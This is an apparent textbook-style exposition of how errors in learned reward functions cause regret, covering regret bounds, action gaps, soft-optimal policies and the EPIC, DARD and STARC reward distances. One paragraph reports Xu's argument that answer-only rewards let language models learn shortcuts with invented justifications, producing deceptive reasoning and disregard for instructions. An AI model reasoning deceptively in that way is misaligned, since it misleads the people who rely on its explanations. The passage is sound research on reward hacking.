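An error in a policy's estimated value does harm only if it leads an agent to follow a worse policy, and regret measures the value lost as a result. If the dynamics are correct and the reward error is at most ε_R in every state, the regret is at most 2ε_R/(1−γ), twice the largest possible evaluation error. The actual regret is often far smaller, because a small reward error may leave the best action unchanged. A low average error on test data is not enough to guarantee this bound, because the error could still exceed ε_R in some states.

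### The regret bound

Let π* be the best policy under the true reward R, and π̂ the best under the learned reward R̂. Adding and subtracting the values of both policies under R̂ splits the regret into three parts:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which R̂ undervalues the truly best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Each is at most ε_R/(1−γ). The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy beats π̂ under R̂. Therefore

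regret ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ)

If training stops early and π̂ falls short of the best value under R̂ by δ, the middle bracket can be as large as δ, so the bound grows by δ.

On the two routes, the brackets are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, which sum to the regret of 0.5, below the bound of 0.6. The loss can reach the bound. If route B had a true reward of 0.94 and a learned reward of 0.97, it would tie with route A under R̂, and an agent that broke the tie in favour of B would lose 0.6.

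An equal reward error on every step changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so only differences between errors matter. The occupancy identity therefore gives a slightly tighter bound, which replaces 2ε_R with the difference between the largest and smallest values of R̂ − R. If R̂ is 0.03 too high everywhere, this bound correctly gives a regret of zero.

Lobel and Parr use the same three brackets for simulators whose dynamics are also wrong. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a version for a known reward and wrong dynamics. Over H steps, the simulator's best policy loses at most 2H²ε_sim in reality, where ε_sim is half the largest L1 distance. In their puck-pushing task, the policy taken straight from the simulator failed in all six trials on a real robot.

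### When an error changes nothing

A reward error can lower route A's learned reward by ε_R and raise route B's by ε_R, so it can close a gap of up to 2ε_R per step. Route A's reward is 0.05 higher per step, so no error below 0.025 can change the choice. With ε_R = 0.024, the regret is zero, although the regret bound allows up to 0.48.

The same reasoning works in any decision process. The action gap of a state is the difference between its highest optimal action value and the next highest. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard result that a reward error of ε_R changes optimal action values by at most ε_R/(1−γ), so the action gap can shrink by at most twice that. If the action gap exceeds 2ε_R/(1−γ) in every state, π̂ always takes an action that is optimal under the true reward, and the regret is zero. On the two routes the action gap is 0.5, so the limit on ε_R is again 0.025.

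This condition becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows. If a decision is worth 0.5 in total and γ is 0.99, the reward error must be below 0.0025. The condition is also stricter than necessary. Learned rewards of 1.03 and 0.98 are off by 0.03, which exceeds the limit, but the agent still takes route A.

A large problem will usually have some states where two actions are nearly equal in value, so the condition fails somewhere. This matters less than one might expect because, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out, a small action gap makes a mistake more likely but also means that the mistake loses little value.

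*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), an analysis of AI systems that search for mathematical proofs, turns this observation into a bound. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated action values. A choice based on those estimates loses nothing where the gap is above 2ε, and at most 2ε elsewhere. Suppose at most a share Cu^β of the policy's visits are to states whose gap is below u. The expected loss per step is then at most 2ε × C(2ε)^β, or C(2ε)^(β+1). With β = 1, halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. With β = 0, which assumes nothing about the gaps, the bound is again proportional to the error. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for policies learned from a fixed dataset, whose regret shrinks faster than the error in the action values.

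Actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a robot's grip, have no second-best action and so no gap, but smoothness can keep the loss small instead. Suppose the agent picks a force a between 0 and 1, the true reward is 1 − (a − 0.5)², and R̂ adds an error of 0.1a. The agent picks 0.55 instead of 0.5 and loses only 0.0025, though the reward error reaches 0.1. Halving the error cuts the loss by a factor of four, to about 0.0006. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves that the loss is of order ε² in a class of smooth continuous problems.

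The error must also be smooth. If R̂ is correct except for a spike of height 0.1 at a = 0.8, the agent chooses that action and loses 0.09. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that even uniformly accurate estimates can make the choice of action unstable when the true values are nearly flat near the best action.

### A smooth value and a jumping policy

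Suppose that route A's learned reward stays at 0.97 while route B's rises gradually from 0.96 to 0.98. The best value under R̂ stays at 9.7 until B reaches 0.97, then climbs steadily to 9.8. But the true value of the chosen route drops abruptly from 10 to 9.5 when B overtakes A. The larger of two continuously changing numbers also changes continuously, even at the point where one overtakes the other, so monitoring only the learned value would not reveal the drop.

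Xu argues that near-ties are common in language-model training. If the reward checks only the final answer, a sound derivation scores the same as a shortcut with an invented justification. A small bonus or penalty, such as one for length, can then determine which the model learns. Xu uses this mechanism to explain several reported failures, including deceptive reasoning and disregard for instructions.

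A near-tie under R̂ is harmless if the choices are also nearly tied under R, because they are then worth about the same. The shortcut is a problem because the designers much prefer the sound derivation and R̂ omits that preference, so the reward error was already large before any bonus broke the tie. A tiny change can determine when the loss appears, but the size of the loss depends on ε_R.

### Errors in a value function can cost more

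Many agents choose actions using a value function, which estimates the total future reward available from each state. They pick the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next state. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved in 1994 that if every estimate is within ε of the optimal value, such an agent's expected discounted reward is at most 2γε/(1−γ) below the optimum.

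Singh and Yee's formula looks almost the same as 2ε_R/(1−γ), but its ε is the error in a state's value, which is a total over many steps, while ε_R is the error in a single step's reward. In the two-route example, a reward error of 0.03 produces a value error of 0.3. Putting 0.3 into Singh and Yee's formula gives a bound of 5.4, nine times the regret bound of 0.6 from 2ε_R/(1−γ).

The larger loss can occur. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and staying in state X gives a reward of 0.46 per step, while leaving gives a reward of 1 and leads to state Y, which gives 1 per step forever. Both states have a true value of 10. Suppose the estimated values are 10.3 for X and 9.7 for Y, so each is off by 0.3. Staying then appears to be worth 0.46 + 0.9 × 10.3 = 9.73, and leaving appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 9.7 = 9.73. An agent that breaks the tie by staying will stay at every step, so its discounted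 return is 4.6, which is 5.4 less than the optimum.

An agent that fully optimises a wrong reward cannot make this mistake. If R̂ is within 0.03 of R, staying forever earns at most 0.49 per step under R̂, or 4.9 in total, while leaving is worth at least 9.7. The agent goes wrong with the value function because no reward that close to R is consistent with both of its estimates, 10.3 for X and 9.7 for Y. If Y is worth 9.7, leaving X is worth at most 1.03 + 0.9 × 9.7 = 9.76, and staying is worth less, so X cannot be worth 10.3.

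### Optimisation selects favourable errors

Even if a learned reward is as likely to be too high as too low, the estimated value of the policy that wins under it tends to be too high. Suppose that the learned reward on each route is wrong by either +0.03 or −0.03, with equal probability and independently of the other route. This gives four equally likely cases:

| Learned reward (A, B) | Route chosen | Estimated value | True value |
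|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03, 0.98 | A | 10.3 | 10 |
| 1.03, 0.92 | A | 10.3 | 10 |
| 0.97, 0.98 | B | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.97, 0.92 | A | 9.7 | 10 |
| Average | | 10.025 | 9.875 |

The estimates for each route are right on average, at 10 for A and 9.5 for B. But the estimate for the chosen route is 0.15 too high on average, because a route is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

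If R̂ values π* correctly on average, the average overestimate of the chosen policy's value is at least as large as the average regret, which is 0.125 here. The chosen policy scores at least as high under R̂ as π* does, so its score is on average at least the true value of π*, which exceeds the chosen policy's true value by the regret.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. If ten routes are equally good and each estimated value is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low with equal probability, the highest estimate will be 0.3 too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Choosing the route with that estimate loses nothing, since all ten are equally good, but the estimate is still misleading. Reinforcement learning effectively compares an enormous number of policies, though their errors are rarely independent.

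All this assumes that the errors average zero before the agent chooses. Deliberately setting the reward low can remove the overestimate and so limit the loss. Timor and colleagues point to a related 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that the gap between a learned reward and a trusted "gold" reward grew with the amount of optimisation. Selection would produce such a gap, but so would a systematic fault in the learned reward that the agent gradually learns to exploit.

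### A small average error gives no protection

Selection is especially dangerous when R̂ has a large error in a state that is rare in the test data. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step in ordinary states, or move to an unusual state at the start and stay there. R̂ is exact except in the unusual state, where it gives 10 instead of the true reward of 0. If the unusual state makes up 0.1% of the data, this error adds only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the average error.

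The policy that stays in the unusual state has an estimated value of 100 and a true value of 0. It is also the best policy under R̂, so the agent follows it and loses the 10 it could have earned elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, we would expect an average reward error of 0.01 to make values wrong by about 0.1. The error in this policy's value is 1,000 times larger because its coverage ratio is 1,000.

Regret also depends on the direction of the error. If R̂ gave −10 in the unusual state, the average error would be the same, but the agent would stay away and lose nothing. Undervaluing a state causes regret only if good policies need to visit it, whereas overvaluing a state can attract an agent that had no other reason to go there.

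### Why soft-optimal policies lose less from small errors

A soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, changes gradually as the reward changes. When the reward error is small, the policy's regret, measured with the bonus included, is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

To see why, let V(R) be the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve under R. For a fixed policy, this total is a linear function of the reward, because neither the policy's path nor its entropy depends on R. If one plots these totals as the reward changes, each policy gives a straight line, and V is the upper edge of all the lines. At R̂, the line for π̂ touches V. As the reward moves from R̂ to R, the total for π̂ follows its line while the best total follows the curve. The regret is the distance between them:

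regret = V(R) − V(R̂) − Σ N_π̂(s, a) [R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)]

Here N_π̂(s, a) is the expected number of times that π̂ takes action a in state s. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For a smooth function, this gap grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch.

In the ordinary case, without an entropy bonus, the upper edge in the same picture consists of straight segments that meet at corners. If R and R̂ lie on the same segment, the regret is zero, as the action-gap condition guarantees. If a corner lies between them, they have different optimal policies.

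A single decision between two actions illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0, and the entropy weight (temperature) α is 1. Then V(R) = ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.3133. If the learned reward R̂ is 0.8 for the better action and still 0 for the other, V(R̂) = 1.1711, and the soft-optimal policy for R̂ takes the better action with probability 0.690. The regret is 1.3133 − 1.1711 − 0.690 × 0.2, or about 0.0042. If the better action's learned reward is 0.9 instead, the regret is about 0.0010, so halving the reward error cuts the regret to roughly a quarter.

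*On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (O'Donoghue, 2022) also expresses the loss in terms of policies instead of rewards. For the entropy bonus, this expression uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence between the action probabilities under R̂ (69.0% and 31.0%) and those under R (73.1% and 26.9%) is again 0.0042.

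For longer tasks, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound how sharply V can curve. Over H undiscounted steps, their argument gives

regret ≤ H²ε_R²/(2α)

The curvature in a given direction is 1/α times the variance of a quantity that depends on the reward error. Errors along a path add up to at most Hε_R, so the variance is at most H²ε_R². The factor of one half comes from the second-order Taylor remainder, which gives the distance between a curve and its tangent.

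The linear bound, 2Hε_R, still holds, because a policy's entropy bonus is the same under both rewards. With H = 10 and ε_R = 0.03, it is 0.6, while the quadratic bound is 0.045 if α = 1 and 4.5 if α = 0.01. A smaller entropy weight makes the curve bend more sharply, until it nearly has corners.

An action gap can protect an ordinary optimal policy completely from small reward errors. In the example, an ordinary optimal agent would take the better action whether its learned reward was 0.8, 0.9 or 1, and would lose nothing. Soft-optimal policies lack this protection. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on their loss that is also quadratic, after setting aside differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour, so every remaining error causes some loss. The quadratic relation also helps explain the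 fast learning rates that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### What the smooth bound costs

The figure of 0.0042 is measured against the best soft-optimal policy, which is itself stochastic. With the true rewards of 1 and 0, that policy takes the worse action 26.9% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.269 below the maximum even if the reward is learned perfectly. Xu describes the same trade-off, in which entropy regularisation makes the policy change continuously with the reward but behave more randomly.

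The entropy bonus also offsets part of the lost reward. When the learned reward is 0.8, the average true reward falls from 0.731 to 0.690, a loss of 0.041, but the learned policy is more random, so its entropy bonus is larger by 0.037. The regret is only the difference, about 0.004. When the learned reward is 0.9, the loss of true reward is 0.020, about half as much. The true reward therefore falls in proportion to the error, and only the sum of true reward and entropy bonus has a quadratic loss.

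Lowering α reduces the randomness, but it doesn't give a quadratic bound on the true reward lost. The entropy of a choice among A actions is at most ln A, so the policy can fall short of the best deterministic one by the soft regret plus αH ln A. Combining this with the quadratic bound gives

lost reward ≤ H²ε_R²/(2α) + αH ln A

The first term grows as α falls, and the second grows as α rises. Choosing α to minimise their sum gives ε_R√(2H³ ln A), which is again proportional to ε_R. For two actions, H = 10 and ε_R = 0.03, this is about 1.12, worse than the 0.6 that the linear bound guarantees for an ordinary optimal policy. The quadratic bound is therefore most useful when randomness is part of the goal, or when the policy is compared with a demonstrator who also behaves randomly.

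### Noise averages out, but bias does not

So far, R̂ has had the same error every time the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. Independent zero-mean noise does less harm than a bias in policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy towards higher reward, because the noise averages out over many runs.

Timor and colleagues give the size of both effects for the REINFORCE method. With K independent runs per update, noise of variance σ² adds at most a fixed multiple of σ²/K to the variance of the update. With a biased reward, the expected squared error of the update is

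(variance of one run's estimate)/K + (length of the bias gradient)²

The bias gradient measures how the total bias a policy collects changes as the policy changes. If every step's reward is too high by the same amount and all runs have the same length, changing the policy does not change the total bias, so the gradient is zero and the bias does no harm. If only route B's reward is too high, each update pushes the policy further towards B than it should, and averaging more runs does not correct this.

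Because rewards are noisy, a fixed labelling budget can go towards more accurate labels or more runs. Suppose that labelling the rewards in one run costs c and gives noise of variance σ²(c). The budget buys a number of runs proportional to 1/c, so the best price minimises c × σ²(c). If doubling the price always cuts the variance by more than half, more accurate labels are the better choice. If part of the noise remains at any price and the rest falls in proportion to 1/c, Timor and colleagues' analysis favours the cheapest labels and as many runs as possible. This calculation counts only the cost of labels and does not address bias.

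Whether an error acts as noise or bias depends on how often it is redrawn. Errors in fresh scores from different human graders may average out. A reward model trained on those scores also has errors that began as random noise, but they stay fixed once its training ends. The same errors then affect every run of the policy, so they act as bias. The developer could reduce them by training the reward model on more labels, but not by running the policy more times.

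### Errors that slow or speed up training

A fixed error can even be useful if training would otherwise get stuck. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient training in which a model chooses among complete outputs. In their simplest setting, each output has its own score, and a higher score makes the output more likely. During training, an output's score changes at a rate equal to

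(probability of the output) × (its reward − the current average reward)

The score of a common, fairly good output can therefore rise much faster than that of a rare, excellent one. In their experiments, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre output has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of producing the best output and a 20% chance of producing the mediocre one. The average reward is −0.62, so the best output's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, while the mediocre output's score rises at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284. The model soon produces the mediocre output almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the updates become tiny, and training stalls.

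Now suppose the learned reward wrongly assigns −1 to the mediocre output. The mediocre output's score falls slightly at first, while the best output's score rises at a rate of 0.020, and the model moves directly towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The reward error is 1.8, which gives a regret bound of 3.6. This bound is useless because rewards only range from −1 to 1. The actual regret after full optimisation is zero, since the best output still has the highest learned reward.

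The same mechanism can make an error harmful without changing which output is best. If a common, bad output wrongly receives a reward of 0.8, training can stall on that output instead. Errors usually matter little when they leave an output's learned reward below the initial average, because that output tends to become less likely whatever its exact reward. The exception is when it is really the best output. Errors on very improbable outputs also usually have little effect, because each output influences the updates in proportion to its probability.

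This last result seems to conflict with the case of the unusual state that made up only 0.1% of the data, but the two assume different amounts of optimisation. Shang and colleagues' theorem covers a limited training time, and it requires the initial probability of the faulty outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as that time grows. The regret bound applies to an agent that has found the best policy under R̂, however unlikely that policy was at the start. Rarity therefore protects a developer only if training stops in time.

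The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple form of policy, so Shang and colleagues also ran experiments with language models. In one, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. In other such cases, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, but the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

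In another experiment, Shang and colleagues tested whether these ideas help to choose a reward model. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the preferred output highest. Their variant does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the worse outputs score below the language model's average reward, since training is unlikely to favour them. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward.

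The variant usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, and choosing a reward model with it led to less regret. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should. Every measure had a correlation below 0.4 with the actual improvement, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

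## Which distance between reward functions predicts the loss?

The regret bound 2ε_R/(1−γ) uses only the largest difference between the true and learned rewards. It is safe but often predicts the loss poorly, because some large differences don't change how a reward ranks policies, while some tiny ones reverse the ranking. Researchers have therefore designed distances that first remove the harmless differences. The STARC distances, introduced in 2023, have the strongest guarantees. A small enough STARC distance ensures that an agent loses only a small share of the value at stake, and a large one means that the learned reward seriously misranks at least one pair of policies. These guarantees hold for one set of dynamics and don't limit the loss in absolute terms.

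### Why numerical closeness misleads

The true reward R is 1.00 per step on route A and 0.95 on route B. Multiplying R by 100 gives 100 and 95. R and 100R differ by as much as 99 per step, so the regret bound allows a loss of up to 1,980. But an agent trained on 100R still takes route A and loses nothing.

Now suppose that the true reward is 0.01R and the learned reward is −0.01R. The rewards for routes A and B are 0.0100 and 0.0095 under the true reward, and −0.0100 and −0.0095 under the learned reward. The two reward functions differ by at most 0.02, but they rank the routes in opposite orders. The agent therefore takes route B and loses 0.005, which is well within the bound of 0.4 but is the most it could have lost.

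### Three changes that preserve the ranking

Rewards often depend on where an action leads, so the reward function takes the form R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state. Three kinds of change to such a function preserve the ranking of policies.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Every policy's value grows or shrinks by that factor.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where the potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. Designers use it to speed up training, for example by rewarding progress towards a goal.

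A short trajectory shows why it is harmless. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent moves from state W to X, then to Y, then to Z, where it stays. The potentials are 2 at W, 5 at X, 1 at Y and 0 at Z. Shaping adds these rewards:

- W to X: 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5
- X to Y: 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1
- Y to Z: 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is 2.5 − 0.9 × 4.1 − 0.81 × 1 = −2. The potentials of X and Y cancel because each is added once and subtracted once with equal weight, so only −Φ(W) remains. If the agent goes straight from W to Y, shaping adds −1.1 and then −1, and the discounted sum is again −2. Shaping lowers the value of every policy that starts at W by 2, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1−γ) in every state.

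S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its expected value for each state and action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If the states are equally likely, swapping the rewards leaves the expected reward at 0.5. If the state with the reward of 1 has a probability of 90%, the swap changes the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.1. Whether a change counts as S′-redistribution therefore depends on the dynamics. Any change to the reward of an impossible transition counts, because that reward has no weight in the expectation.

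Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that, for given dynamics, starting distribution and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. A good distance for that setting should therefore be zero in exactly these cases.

### EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how well the policy does under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test makes a good reward look bad if training fails, and can also make a bad reward look good. For example, suppose a user ranks three destinations A, B, C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable it goes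 to C, the user's last choice.

Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the rewards directly. It first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are independent random states from the same distribution. Shaping adds −Φ(s) and γΦ(s′) to the first term. The average reward for leaving s contains the same −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels it. Likewise, adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the γΦ(s′). The last term cancels the average potentials that remain, since S and S′ have the same distribution.

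EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is

D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so R and 100R are at distance 0, while 0.01R and −0.01R are at distance 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that

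regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D_EPIC/(1−γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The factor K resembles the coverage ratio. At every time step, neither reward's optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the chosen distribution. For a uniform distribution, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 32 states and 4 actions, this gives 4,096, and 16K is then over 65,000, so the bound is usually informative only when the distance is tiny.

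EPIC was more useful in practice than this suggests. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways. Two of the learned rewards were at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one, and policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two, learned by inverse reinforcement learning, were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them scored −27 and −31. The distances also separated good rewards from bad ones in a second maze with the wall moved.

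They also built a reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near a "mirage", a spot behind the wall that gives a higher reward than the real goal. Policies trained on it scored −30. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because both policies rarely go near the mirage. On transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which gets round the wall and then wanders, the distance was 0.40.

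### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form pairs each state with randomly chosen next states, many of which the agent could never reach in one step. A learned reward has no training data for these impossible transitions, so its values there may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

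Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. The canonical form becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

EPIC and DARD ranked two learned rewards differently in a simulated robot-arm task. Training with a model fitted to reward labels gave a score of 82.3, about the same as with the true reward (82.4), while training with a model learned from preference comparisons gave only 32.8. EPIC placed the preference model slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the other model. DARD ranked them correctly, with the preference model at 0.064 and the other at 0.050. In another task, Wulfe and colleagues took a reward equivalent to the true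 one and replaced its values on impossible transitions with random noise. The DARD distance between the altered reward and the true one was 0, while the EPIC distance was 0.64, nearly as large as for an unrelated reward.

DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, which is common in robot tasks with short time steps, because small errors in the reward model can then dominate the comparison. The last term in its canonical form can still involve impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and may be unreachable from S′. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

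### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, compare

*STARC* ("standardised reward comparison"; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances. Each one removes all three harmless differences between reward functions, then measures the difference that remains.

1. Canonicalise. A linear function c replaces each reward with an equivalent one, so that two rewards get the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
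2. Normalise. Divide the canonical reward by its size, which removes positive scaling. A reward that is zero everywhere after the first step stays as it is.
3. Compare. Measure the distance between the two results, using any norm or any distance that stays within constant factors of one.

One way to canonicalise is to pick any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

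where V(s) is the value of following π from state s, and S′ has the true distribution of next states. The result is the advantage of action a: how much more the agent earns by taking a now and then following π than by following π from the start. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the value terms cancel it. Skalse and colleagues call this method value-adjusted levelling (VAL).

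As an example of a STARC distance, suppose the agent also has a route C whose true reward is 0. The learned reward is 0.97 on A, 0.98 on B and 0 on C. The fixed policy picks each route a third of the time. In this version, the size of a reward is the difference between the values of its best and worst policies, and the distance is the largest remaining difference between the two rewards.

| | True reward (A, B, C) | Learned reward (A, B, C) |
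|---|---|---|
| Value of each route | 10, 9.5, 0 | 9.7, 9.8, 0 |
| Canonical reward at the start | 3.5, 3.0, −6.5 | 3.2, 3.3, −6.5 |
| After dividing by the size | 0.350, 0.300, −0.650 | 0.327, 0.337, −0.663 |

The canonical rewards are zero after the start, since the agent has no more choices. The largest difference in the last row is 0.037, on route B. The regret is 0.5, which is 5% of the range from 0 to 10.

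Without route C, the same calculation gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the distance is 1. The agent still loses 0.5, but its value can now only range from 9.5 to 10, so this is the largest possible loss.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance d. It is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

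J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ U × (max J_R − min J_R) × d(R, R̂)

The bracket is the attainable range, the true value of the best policy minus that of the worst. The condition covers every pair of policies, so it applies even if training stops before finding the best policy under R̂. With three routes, for example, training might stop at a policy that takes B 99% of the time and C the rest. Its value under the learned reward is 9.702, just above route A's 9.7, but its true value is 9.405, so the loss is 0.595 instead of 0.5.

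A distance is complete if a large value always reflects a real disagreement. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies ranked this way has

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≥ L × (max J_R − min J_R) × d(R, R̂)

The constants may depend on the environment and the choice of distance, but not on the rewards. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

For the version in the table, the sup-norm regret bound gives U directly. For the two standardised rewards, it limits the loss to 2d/(1−γ) as a share of the range. With d = 0.037 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 73%, while the actual loss is 5%. The bound is loose here because it allows an error of 0.037 at every step, whereas the standardised rewards differ only at the first step.

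Completeness has a geometric explanation. The occupancies of all policies, plotted as points, fill a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a vector pointing in the direction in which value increases. Canonicalisation removes the part of the vector that makes no difference within the shape, and normalisation removes differences in length, so two rewards then differ only by the angle between their vectors. If that angle is not zero, there are two policies that are equally good under R̂ but not under R, and the difference in their values under R grows with the angle.

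Any two distances that are both sound and complete are within constant factors of each other. If d₁ and d₂ are two such distances, then for any pair of rewards, the largest possible loss, as a share of the range, is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂. Therefore d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve substantially on STARC. But the constants can be large, and the two distances may still differ on which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward.

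Completeness also concerns the worst pair of policies, which may not include the policy the agent ends up with. Suppose the learned reward is right about route A but swaps B and C. The distance is 0.95, yet a fully trained agent takes route A and loses nothing. The large distance would be a useful warning if route A might close or training might stop early.

### How well the distances predict regret

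Skalse and colleagues compared the distances experimentally in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They created pairs of random rewards and moved from one to the other in 16 steps, which gave 49,152 reward pairs, some nearly identical and others unrelated. For each pair, they found the best policy under each reward, measured how much it lost under the other reward as a share of the range, and averaged the two losses.

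The experiments covered 223 distances, most of which combined a canonicalisation method with different norms for the other two steps. With the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which EPIC and DARD normally use, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. The L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) raised the correlation for STARC with VAL to 0.873.

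The full results show how much depends on the norms. The table covers all the combinations that include a normalisation step.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norm in both steps | Best norms | Worst norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

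The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't strictly a STARC distance, because its canonical form doesn't remove S′-redistribution. But its last step used a norm that weights each transition by its probability. This norm ignores impossible transitions, so it may have a similar effect. DARD with well-chosen norms also beat STARC with the L2 norm. STARC's clearest advantage is its reliability. Even its worst version had a correlation of 0.707, while the other methods sometimes had almost none. Normalisation was also essential, since no version of VAL had a correlation above 0.171 without it.

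The test suited STARC because the dynamics were known, regret was measured as a share of the range, and the environments were small enough to calculate the distance exactly. In larger environments, a developer has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues tested this with Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, comparing the true reward with four others using VAL and the L2 norm. With these, equivalent rewards are at distance 0, unrelated rewards at about 1.41 and opposite rewards at 2.

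| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the equivalent reward should have a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues think the error probably arises because the estimate sums absolute values, so random errors increase the distance instead of cancelling. Such estimates can still rank several candidate rewards, but using 0.90 in a regret bound would make a good reward look bad.

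### What EPIC's critics and its designers want

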